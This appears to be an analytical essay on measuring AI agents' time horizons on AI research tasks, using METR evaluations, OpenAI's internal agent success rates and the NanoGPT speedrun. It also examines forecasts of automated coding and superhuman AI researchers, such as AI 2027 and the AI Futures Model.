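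The failures that would also occur in a terminal are more worrying for forecasts of AI research. In 2024 the typical failure on OSWorld was a misplaced click. *OSWorld 2.0* describes models that handle individual actions well but forget constraints, miss messages that arrive while they are working, and guess when they should ask. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from or repairing mistakes. Most of METR's software tasks barely test these abilities, because the instructions contain nearly everything the solver needs and nothing changes unless the solver changes it. The gap between the two domains is therefore probably due partly to scattered and changing information, and only partly to the mouse and screen. A research agent would meet the same difficulty in a terminal when a colleague changes the plan halfway through an experiment, or when the reason for an odd result is in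 a log file from last month.

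## Research work that is hard to score: open-ended tests and the laboratories' own records

Most time horizons so far have been measured on tasks whose results a program can check, which leaves out AI research tasks that require judgment. Evaluators have tried to measure this work with open-ended tests, in which experts rate a model's output. Some laboratories have also begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at the tasks their own staff give them.

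### The cost of timing and judging long tasks

Measuring a time horizon requires human completion times, which are expensive to collect for long tasks. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, at its minimum rate of $50 an hour. He doubts METR could recruit many experienced programmers for such tasks, because a lot of them would have to quit their jobs.

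Scoring is even harder. Lee writes that in a real workplace, tasks are connected to other tasks, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether someone did a job well. Employers also struggle to judge this kind of work when humans do it. Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and those they care about.

Automatic scoring can mislead even when the task is ordinary programming. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, real issues from software projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers read 15 of the submissions and found none fit to merge as it stood. The model is old and the sample small, so the numbers don't describe current systems, but the problem may persist. In late 2026, OpenAI's researchers reported that work which looked finished could contain mistakes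 that took a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

### METR's judgment tests

METR extended its measurements on November 20, 2026, with a capability update by Kinniment and colleagues that focuses on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added tasks far longer than those in its original suite, along with more open-ended ones. On tasks that a program can check, the horizon kept growing exponentially.

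The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates. An error confined to the longest tasks would change the measured doubling time, although an error by the same factor across all tasks would not. For example, if the best horizon really rises from 16 to 32 hours in four months, but METR's estimates for tasks longer than 16 hours are twice the true times, the chart would show a rise from 16 to 64 hours. The doubling time would then appear to be two months instead of four.

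METR also gave models two tasks that depend on judgment. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research and is hard to automate. A good evaluation has to measure an ability that matters, separate strong systems from weak ones and resist cheating, and no program can check whether a design does all this.

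Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two findings are consistent if the bar is a minimum standard of competence and a useful evaluation has to be much better than that. The ratings show that models improved, but they can't give a doubling time because the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" has no unit. Matt Putz, one of the update's co-authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

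Another limitation is that all the raters work for METR. They design evaluations for a living, so they are well qualified, but they judged the designs partly by whether they would use them. A larger group of raters from several organisations would show how much of the result depends on METR's taste.

In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which contains arguments that people have rated for quality. METR (2026) used that dataset in September for one of the five tasks in its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5. Because the human ratings already exist, a program can compare a model's scores with them, which makes the judgment task almost checkable.

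This makes the test easy to repeat, but it also limits what a good result would show. A model that matches the raters has learned to agree with them, and the raters may be wrong. Developers could also train a model on such ratings, much as they train models on contest mathematics. The model's scores would then improve faster than its judgment on questions nobody has rated. The shortfall METR found is therefore more informative than a success would have been, because models fell short even on a form of judgment that is comparatively easy to train.

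### Measuring an open-ended project in dollars

Some research has a measurable result but no natural end point. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. A pass mark makes little sense for work with no end point, so METR compared how much improvement people and AI agents get for the same money.

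The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same gain. At smaller budgets the agent is better value, because it finds easy improvements faster and more cheaply. As the budget grows, the agent runs out of good ideas sooner than a person does. The budget includes human labour, the agent's running costs and the computing used in experiments.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the project's most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each one-percent speedup, which METR put at about $2,500 at $150 an hour. If each one-percent gain had taken 16 hours throughout the project, the 33-fold speedup, equivalent to about 350 such gains in succession, would have taken some 5,600 hours. That is nearly three years of one person's work,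 too long to measure by timing a series of contractors.

Six models then worked on the problem independently, starting from a version that people had already optimised heavily, with up to $10,000 each. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's rate, a person would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

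The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, the largest budget at which the best agent still matches a person on this one project. That sum would pay for 22 hours of human work, but it measures something different from METR's software horizon of 16 hours or more, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time.

METR calls its estimate that people need 16 hours per percent very uncertain. If they need only eight, they overtake the agents at a smaller budget and the horizons shrink. The estimate could also plausibly be too low, because it may partly reflect the project's early days, when improvements were easier to find, whereas the agents started when few were left.

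According to the interviews, contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so progress on the speedrun depends heavily on guessing which ideas deserve an experiment. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, although many were not very original. This is a more favourable verdict than METR's staff gave on the evaluation designs, perhaps because an agent working on the speedrun gets a numerical result after every experiment and can drop a bad idea once it has tested it. The agents had newer successors by METR's November update, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

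### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

Tests like these cover a handful of tasks. OpenAI has a much larger record, the requests its researchers make to coding agents every day. It first published success rates from this record in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September 6. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each request succeeded and sorted them by the estimated time a person would need. It left out requests whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

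Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the result in either direction. If 70 of 100 requests have a clear outcome and 35 of those succeed, the reported rate is 50%. The true rate would be 35% if every uncertain request failed and 65% if they all succeeded. OpenAI's classifier can recognise success most easily on tasks with a definite result, so the record probably over-represents those tasks.

The September post also counted successes in which people helped. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The company's second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of November 18, has a longer series and reports how often agents completed tasks on their own:

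| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied far more between kinds of work than between these two task lengths. The figures in the next table come from OpenAI's post and from a Russian report on it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

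| Kind of work | Success rate of agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The low rates in the bottom two rows are surprising because the work is mostly software engineering, where benchmark horizons are long. Part of the gap may come from task length, which probably differs between rows, since answering a question usually takes less time than building a training environment. But the low rates could also mean that code inside a laboratory is harder for an agent than code in a benchmark. Laboratory code has to work with large existing systems, and an agent may not know what the owners of those systems expect from them.

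OpenAI had announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October success rates along a logistic curve gives an agent working alone about a 17% chance of completing a task of three working days. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since its definition allows for human direction, but such an intern still needs a supervisor for most work of that length.

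The record also leaves out most of the work that researchers still do themselves. OpenAI classified its agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of it in August. When OpenAI asked its staff where the main ideas for its recent models had come from, they mostly credited people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

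These are recollections, and people may underrate how much a tool contributed to an idea they discussed with it. Still, the recollections fit METR's tests, in which models were weakest at deciding what to do. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

OpenAI's staff find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people in the research organisation, the median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. All of them work for a company that sells such agents, and the trades were hypothetical. The answers also can't be converted into a time horizon, because an agent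 that fails half the time can still be very useful if it is fast and someone can quickly spot the failures.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to quantify his objection to benchmark horizons and the forecasts based on them. He prefers the 80% horizon to the usual 50% one. By his reading, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes. He gets about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data and that it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

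For the benchmark side, Naam predicts horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for a model across many tests. The rule of thumb is that, among the models METR has measured, about five extra points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. The predicted horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, which implies predictions of roughly nine hours and six hours.

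Naam anticipates the reply that exponential growth soon makes up such a difference. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, a constant gap would make forecasts based on benchmarks about 20 months early. His second claim is more damaging to these forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the delay keeps getting longer. Google's chart covers a single period and can't show whether the same is true there.

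### How much the slope matters

OpenAI's two published rows allow a rough check on the growth rate. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the 2-to-4-hour group is about 2.8 hours and the middle of the 4-to-8-hour group is about 5.7 hours, one doubling longer. The slope β is therefore the difference in log-odds between the rows. It was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, compared with the 0.6 that METR finds typical of its software suite. This suggests that task length measures difficulty in real research work about as well as it does in METR's tests.

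The table shows the resulting horizons, first with a separate slope for each month and then with a single slope of 0.58, the average of the two monthly slopes.

| Calculation | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, one slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
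| 80% horizon, one slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon in October matches Naam's figure of 16 minutes and, as he argues, has barely grown since March. The match is partly coincidence, because Naam adjusted his figure upwards, while the table uses OpenAI's published rates. With one slope, the same four percentages give an 80% horizon that doubles every three and a half months, close to the 89-day doubling time that METR measured on its own suite for the period since 2024. The 50% horizon doubles every three and a half to five months either way.

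The slow growth that Naam reports therefore depends on the part of the curve furthest from the published figures. Both rows are below 50% success, so estimating the 80% horizon means extrapolating to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the shorter group. OpenAI also has data on shorter tasks, which would show whether the curve has really become flatter. If it has, agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, and the 80% horizon is a poor summary of their progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single shared slope usually predicts better than separate slopes on METR's software suite, but nobody has tested this on real requests.

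### Newcomers, vague requests and changing delegation

Naam's comparison of levels has a separate problem, which he partly acknowledges. METR's human times are for newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the five issues from METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, the same task would count as much shorter in OpenAI's record than in METR's suite. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold, which would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. That is less than seven months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

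Whether the correction applies depends on whose time OpenAI's classifier estimates. The September post says only that it is the time a human would take. If the estimate is for a typical engineer without inside knowledge, the gap stays at 33. OpenAI could check this by having some researchers record how long they spend on a sample of the same tasks.

The gap at 50% success is easier to explain this way. OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October, by the calculation above. METR put the software horizon at 16 hours or more in May, at least seven times longer. If software horizons kept doubling every four months until October, the ratio would be about 17, near the top of the range for newcomers and insiders. Agents may therefore do roughly as well on real requests as the benchmark predicts, once both horizons are measured on the same time scale.

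The benchmark figures at 80% are also uncertain. The ECI rule extrapolates from models METR has measured to newer ones it has not, and an error of five points on the index would change the result by a factor of two. According to the LessWrong analysis of METR's data, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. If that is right, most of the gap comes from inflated benchmark horizons, which supports Naam's criticism of the chart but means the real-world figures are less disappointing than they look.

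Real requests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, such as when a researcher asks for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool breaks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this. The size of the allowance strongly affects the 80% horizon. Suppose that one request in ten can't succeed whatever the agent does. To reach 80% overall, the agent must complete 89% of the others. At a β of 0.6, this makes the measured 80% horizon 2.2 times shorter than it would be with clear requests, but the 50% horizon only 1.3 times shorter. If two requests in ten couldn't succeed, no task would be short enough for 80% success, and the 80% horizon would not exist.

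A change in the share of hopeless requests would also affect the growth rate. An increase from 5% to 12% would hide a doubling of the 80% horizon. This is plausible because researchers who trust an agent more may explain less and hand over vaguer problems. OpenAI found that its staff delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. Estimating how long each task would take a human would not fully correct for this, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

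Changes in what researchers delegate can also make progress look faster than it is, and OpenAI warned in November that they may explain part of the rise in success. For example, if agents split their work evenly between monitoring training runs and writing code to run finished models, the rates above would give an average success of 52%. If the share of monitoring rose to 70%, the average would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

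OpenAI could separate these effects by keeping a few hundred past requests, with their original files and tools, and giving the same set to each new model. This set would still leave out the requests that researchers never make because they expect the agent to fail, which probably include many of the judgment tasks on which METR's staff found models weakest.

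## Forecasts that take software as the anchor

The best-known forecasts of automated AI research started from METR's software series, even though benchmark horizons may not carry over to real research. One of them, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, underlies *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research within a few years. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained in *Timelines Forecast* how they arrived at the forecast's dates.

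They forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, a company has one if it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers the coding in AI research, such as implementing experiments, but not deciding which experiments to run.

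Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would then make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times. They treated algorithms as half of AI progress and computing power as the other half. By Lifland's estimate, overall progress would therefore be about 4.75 times faster, and a time horizon that had been doubling every four and a half months would double about once a month. They also expected the first superhuman coder to judge which ideas are worth pursuing at least as well as an average researcher at a leading company. The definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require this skill, called research taste, but it would make a quick move from automated coding to automated research more plausible.

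### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in early 2025. They chose 80% because AI systems' skills are more uneven than people's. Lifland thought the systems of the time might need more than 90%, but expected later ones to have more even skills.

Jurkovic and Lifland set the doubling time of AI time horizons at 4.5 months, a compromise between seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

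The doubling time could also change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, and a 10% chance that each doubling would take 10% longer. The argument for faster doublings is that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

The table applies these assumptions from March 2025, using a 2,000-hour working year. It leaves out any speedup from AI systems that help with research.

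| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each doubling 10% faster | Constant 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10.0 | August 2027 | December 2028 | February 2031 |
| 6 months (1,000 hours) | 12.0 | November 2027 | September 2029 | March 2033 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | April 2028 | April 2031 | March 2039 |

The assumption about growth affects the forecast date more than the required horizon does. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, raising the requirement from six weeks to ten years delays the date by only eight months, and no requirement could delay it past December 2028, because even infinitely many doublings would take a total of 45 months. If doublings get slower, the same change in the requirement delays the date by eight years.

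Lifland and Jurkovic then made two smaller adjustments, adding four months for making the system fast and cheap enough and subtracting 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than they release. Lifland's median for this method was August 2027, earlier than any date in his row of the table, because his simulation also assumed that AI systems would speed up research well before they could do all the coding. In May 2025 he moved the median to February 2029. The largest single change, 13 months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort.

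It is too early to tell from later data which growth assumption was right. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the 80% horizon would reach about 80 minutes by February 2026 with a constant doubling time and about 95 minutes with a shrinking one. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. This is slightly closer to the constant-rate prediction, but the two predictions differ by much less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon.

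### How the forecast allows for real work

Lifland's ten-year requirement includes a 20-fold adjustment for the difference between METR's tasks and real ones. He thought a superhuman coder would need a six-month horizon on real work, timed against the best people with strong incentives. He raised that to ten years for an extrapolation of METR's own suite, with its existing method of timing people. The adjustment adds 4.3 doublings, which delays the forecast date by 19 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling, but by only five months if doublings get faster.

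METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues, so this difference alone may account for much of the 20-fold adjustment. If the ratio holds for long projects, a factor of 1.1 to 4 remains for everything else that makes real work harder, such as vague instructions and results that no test can check.

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which estimates these difficulties separately. It starts from the date when AI systems match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. On Lifland and Jurkovic's curve, that date falls in 2026. The method then adds the time needed to overcome each remaining difficulty. The table gives the median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace, including those of professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

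| Remaining difficulty | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (about one month, at 80% reliability) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

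Without the first row and the row for speed and cost, the allowance for real work is about 18 months for Lifland, 11 for Jurkovic and 48 for FutureSearch. At 4.5 months per doubling, Lifland's 18 months equal about four doublings, or a 15-fold increase, close to the 20-fold adjustment in his other method. FutureSearch's larger allowance helps explain why its overall median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

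The row for working without tests and detailed instructions matters most for research, but the evidence behind it was thin. Jurkovic compared models' performance on METR's cleaner and messier tasks and found that performance on the messier ones lagged by about 15 months for tasks under an hour and about seven months for longer tasks. He expected systems that could already handle very long projects to have closed about half of the gap. FutureSearch was more worried, partly because AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked it about three times. Agents that rely on frequent scoring to improve their work have little to guide them on tasks without a score.

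In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder exists. Halfway to that point, AI research in the simulation could run about three times faster instead of the intended 1.9 times. The error made this second method's median about nine months too early.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models did, largely because it assumes less AI speedup before that point. It also forecasts an easier milestone, the automated coder, which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

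The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, still used METR's time horizon to define how capable an automated coder had to be. It moved the forecasts earlier after METR released its enlarged task suite and new models continued the fast trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

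| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | 2027, previously about 2030 |

A rough calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Going from an 80% horizon of about an hour to one of three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old doubling time. The shorter doubling time cuts 19 months from that, and the lower requirement cuts another six. The remaining 44 months, counted from February 2026, end in October 2029. His median was more than a year earlier because he assumed that progress would accelerate.

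Kokotajlo's one-year requirement also involves a judgment about real work. If the same ratio between newcomers and insiders applies here, a one-year task on METR's scale would take an insider between three and ten weeks. Whether an agent that can do such projects could replace a company's engineers depends on how much of their work consists of larger or vaguer projects.

By August the AI Futures Project itself wrote that using time horizons this way had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagreed strongly about whether doublings would get faster, which could greatly change the forecast date. The project therefore added two anchors, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Its forecasters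 give coding uplift the most weight.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, defined as uplift minus one, grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means no speedup. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

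Using the required uplift of 32 from the project's full model, instead of 20, delays the date by less than four months. Present uplift affects the date more, and estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo took 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and the geometric mean in an internal Anthropic survey from April was 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 would put the automated coder in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 would put it in September 2027. METR thought its study understated the effect because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, while employees of an AI company may overestimate it.

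One important advantage of uplift over a benchmark horizon as an anchor is that it describes the work engineers do, with large codebases and unclear instructions, so it needs no separate adjustment for real work. It still covers only coding. The project's forecasters found that all three anchors gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. However, the same people chose the parameters for each anchor, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

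The August update also estimated that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The update stated that its forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The project's earlier documents had implied that its dates allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had assumed none.

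In November the project turned to later milestones. A superhuman AI researcher can take over all of AI research, including choosing what to work on. A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to the blogger Zvi, who quotes the update at length in *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the project's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

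The main cause was METR's November assessment of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

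This is more direct evidence than a time horizon, because it concerns the speed of AI development itself. But Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's estimate applies to tasks that are easy to measure, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were their coding uplift, Kokotajlo's simple method would put an automated coder about four months away. Progress had less than doubled, though, so either the staff overestimated their gains or much of the extra work contributed little to better models. Progress also depends on computing power, which more productive staff can't replace.

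Faster progress on benchmarks won't lead to a superhuman AI researcher unless research taste also improves. The August update cites preliminary results from the evaluator P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Taste on questions without verifiable answers matters more for such a researcher, and models were still weak at this in METR's November tests. Zvi thinks the project has updated somewhat too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and he objects that forecasters should have made much of this update months earlier.

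### METR's simpler model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published an eight-parameter model, which METR describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It forecasts that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. That was close to Lifland's median for an automated coder at the time, although Kwa's milestone covers more of the research process.

Kwa's main objection to the AI Futures Model was its sensitivity to a single parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to a copy of his note on Longterm Wiki, changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In the table above, the same ten-year requirement gives 2028 or 2039 depending on whether doublings get faster or slower. Kwa suspected that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the parameter,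 and he preferred rough estimates of uplift. Six months later, the AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight.

Kwa's model also simplifies by treating research taste and software engineering as a single skill, so it can't represent a period in which AI writes all the code while people still choose the experiments. He therefore regards it as a forecast of when research becomes automated, not of how fast AI improves afterwards.

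### Why forecasters chose software

The strongest argument for using software as the anchor is that coding makes up so much of AI research. Researchers write code to prepare data, train models, run experiments and analyse results, so an AI system that speeds up coding helps at every stage. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, even though coding is only part of their job. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful because AI-written code can be longer than necessary. Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

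Software also has far better data than other domains on how long tasks take people, because METR timed people on most of its original tasks. The AI Futures Project wrote in April that the METR trend was flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. An equally detailed series for research judgment would be a better anchor for forecasts of the later milestones, but none exists.

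The trend is also likely to continue for a large part of the work, because a program can check it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* identifies software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources, and among these, tasks that need few new ideas. Building a training pipeline with a known correct output fits this description, but inventing a new training method doesn't. Models improved quickly in this area during 2025, when METR's 50% horizon doubled about every three and a half months.

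### Epoch's objections

Epoch AI made three objections to treating METR's time horizons as a measure of general automation. In 2025, METR's chart seemed to show that AI could do hour-long tasks, yet people were still writing their own emails, which take a few minutes.

The main objection to forecasting from software time horizons is that time horizons are specific to a domain. This matters more for forecasts about the whole economy than for forecasts of an automated coder, since coding is the domain METR measured. It also matters for forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, whose work includes choosing problems and interpreting unexpected results. *AI 2027* dealt with this by excluding such work from its first milestone and by expecting average research taste to arrive with automated coding. If taste arrives several years later, even a correct forecast of automated coding would give too early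 a date for automated research.

Epoch also argues that many real tasks require success rates of 95% or more. By its simple extrapolation, a 99% horizon is about 100 times shorter than a 50% horizon, so the one-hour horizons of early 2025 would shrink to under a minute. Lifland and Jurkovic use an 80% success rate, which is still below that requirement. If a superhuman coder had to be 99% reliable, the same curve would require an 80% horizon 25 times longer. That is 4.6 more doublings, which would delay the forecast by 21 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

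That is probably too strict, because people fail too. METR's contractors completed only about half of the one-hour tasks, though partly because many gave up early. Companies can also run cheap agents several times when tests can identify the correct result. But retries help less than independent attempts would, because on METR's suite a system usually passes or fails all its attempts at a given task.

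Epoch's remaining objection is that people do tasks in bundles that are hard to separate. An AI system can write a fluent reply to an email about a job, but the right reply depends on whether the recipient wants the job, when they are free and what they discussed last week. In software engineering, a change to a company's training code may likewise depend on a failed experiment that nobody wrote up. The closest difficulty in Lifland and Jurkovic's second method is learning the skills specific to AI companies, to which they gave 1.7 and 0.4 months. Those estimates look very low next to the gap between METR's newcomers and maintainers, which is worth 10 to 19 months at 4.5 months per doubling. An agent could close some of that gap by reading a company's code and messages, but it would still lack context from unrecorded conversations.

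### Whether a month or a year would be enough

Forecasters who agree on the trend can still disagree about how long a horizon automated AI research requires. In an online discussion in 2025, one forecaster extended METR's recent trend to one-month software tasks by the end of 2027, and expected automated AI research by the end of 2028. A reader objected that this left very little time to get from month-long tasks that are easy to check to all of AI research. The forecaster agreed that even a one-year horizon at 50% reliability would very likely be too short. His 2028 date relied on AI systems speeding up research before they could do all of it, and on the chance of new breakthroughs. He guessed that the 50% horizon would reach about ten years by the end of 2028.

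Going from one month to ten years of work within a year takes 6.9 doublings, or one every seven or eight weeks. That is more than twice as fast as the four-month doubling time used in the first part of his forecast. The software trend therefore supports his date for one-month tasks, but most of the remaining progress to automated research depends on acceleration that had not yet happened.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. Few engineers spend a year alone on one well-defined task, and the forecaster was unsure what tasks lasting several years should look like. Another participant argued that people can work for years because they keep learning and manage their memories, whereas models reach longer horizons by getting better at programming. On this view, the trend could slow as computing power runs short, or jump if developers find a way for models to keep learning as they work.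 Neither change would be visible in the data available at the time, since METR's longest tasks took people about a day or less.

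## Forecasts from the slowest tasks or from a weighted mix

The software trend is a poor guide to progress on research skills that AI may learn more slowly. METR wrote in its July 2025 comparison of domains that the date and speed of automation will probably depend on how fast AI progresses on the last skills it acquires. Suppose AI systems can write code, run experiments and analyse the results, but can't interpret the figures in other people's papers. A person still has to interpret those figures, so AI hasn't fully automated research, however long its software horizon is.

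The skill that AI acquires last determines the date of full automation, almost by definition. Its effect on the speed of research before then is less clear, because researchers may be able to compensate for a scarce skill by using more of the other inputs.

### One threshold, four anchors

The table below illustrates how much the choice of anchor matters, using the threshold from METR's original forecast, which was one month of human work (167 hours) at 50% success. The table is not itself a forecast. It uses round numbers from METR's 2025 comparison and assumes each doubling time has stayed constant since March 2025.

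| Anchor | Horizon in March 2025 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 minutes | 3 months | 6.6 | 20 | November 2026 |
| Software | 100 minutes | 4 months | 6.6 | 27 | June 2027 |
| 80% software, 20% computer use | 46 minutes | 4 months | 7.8 | 31 | October 2027 |
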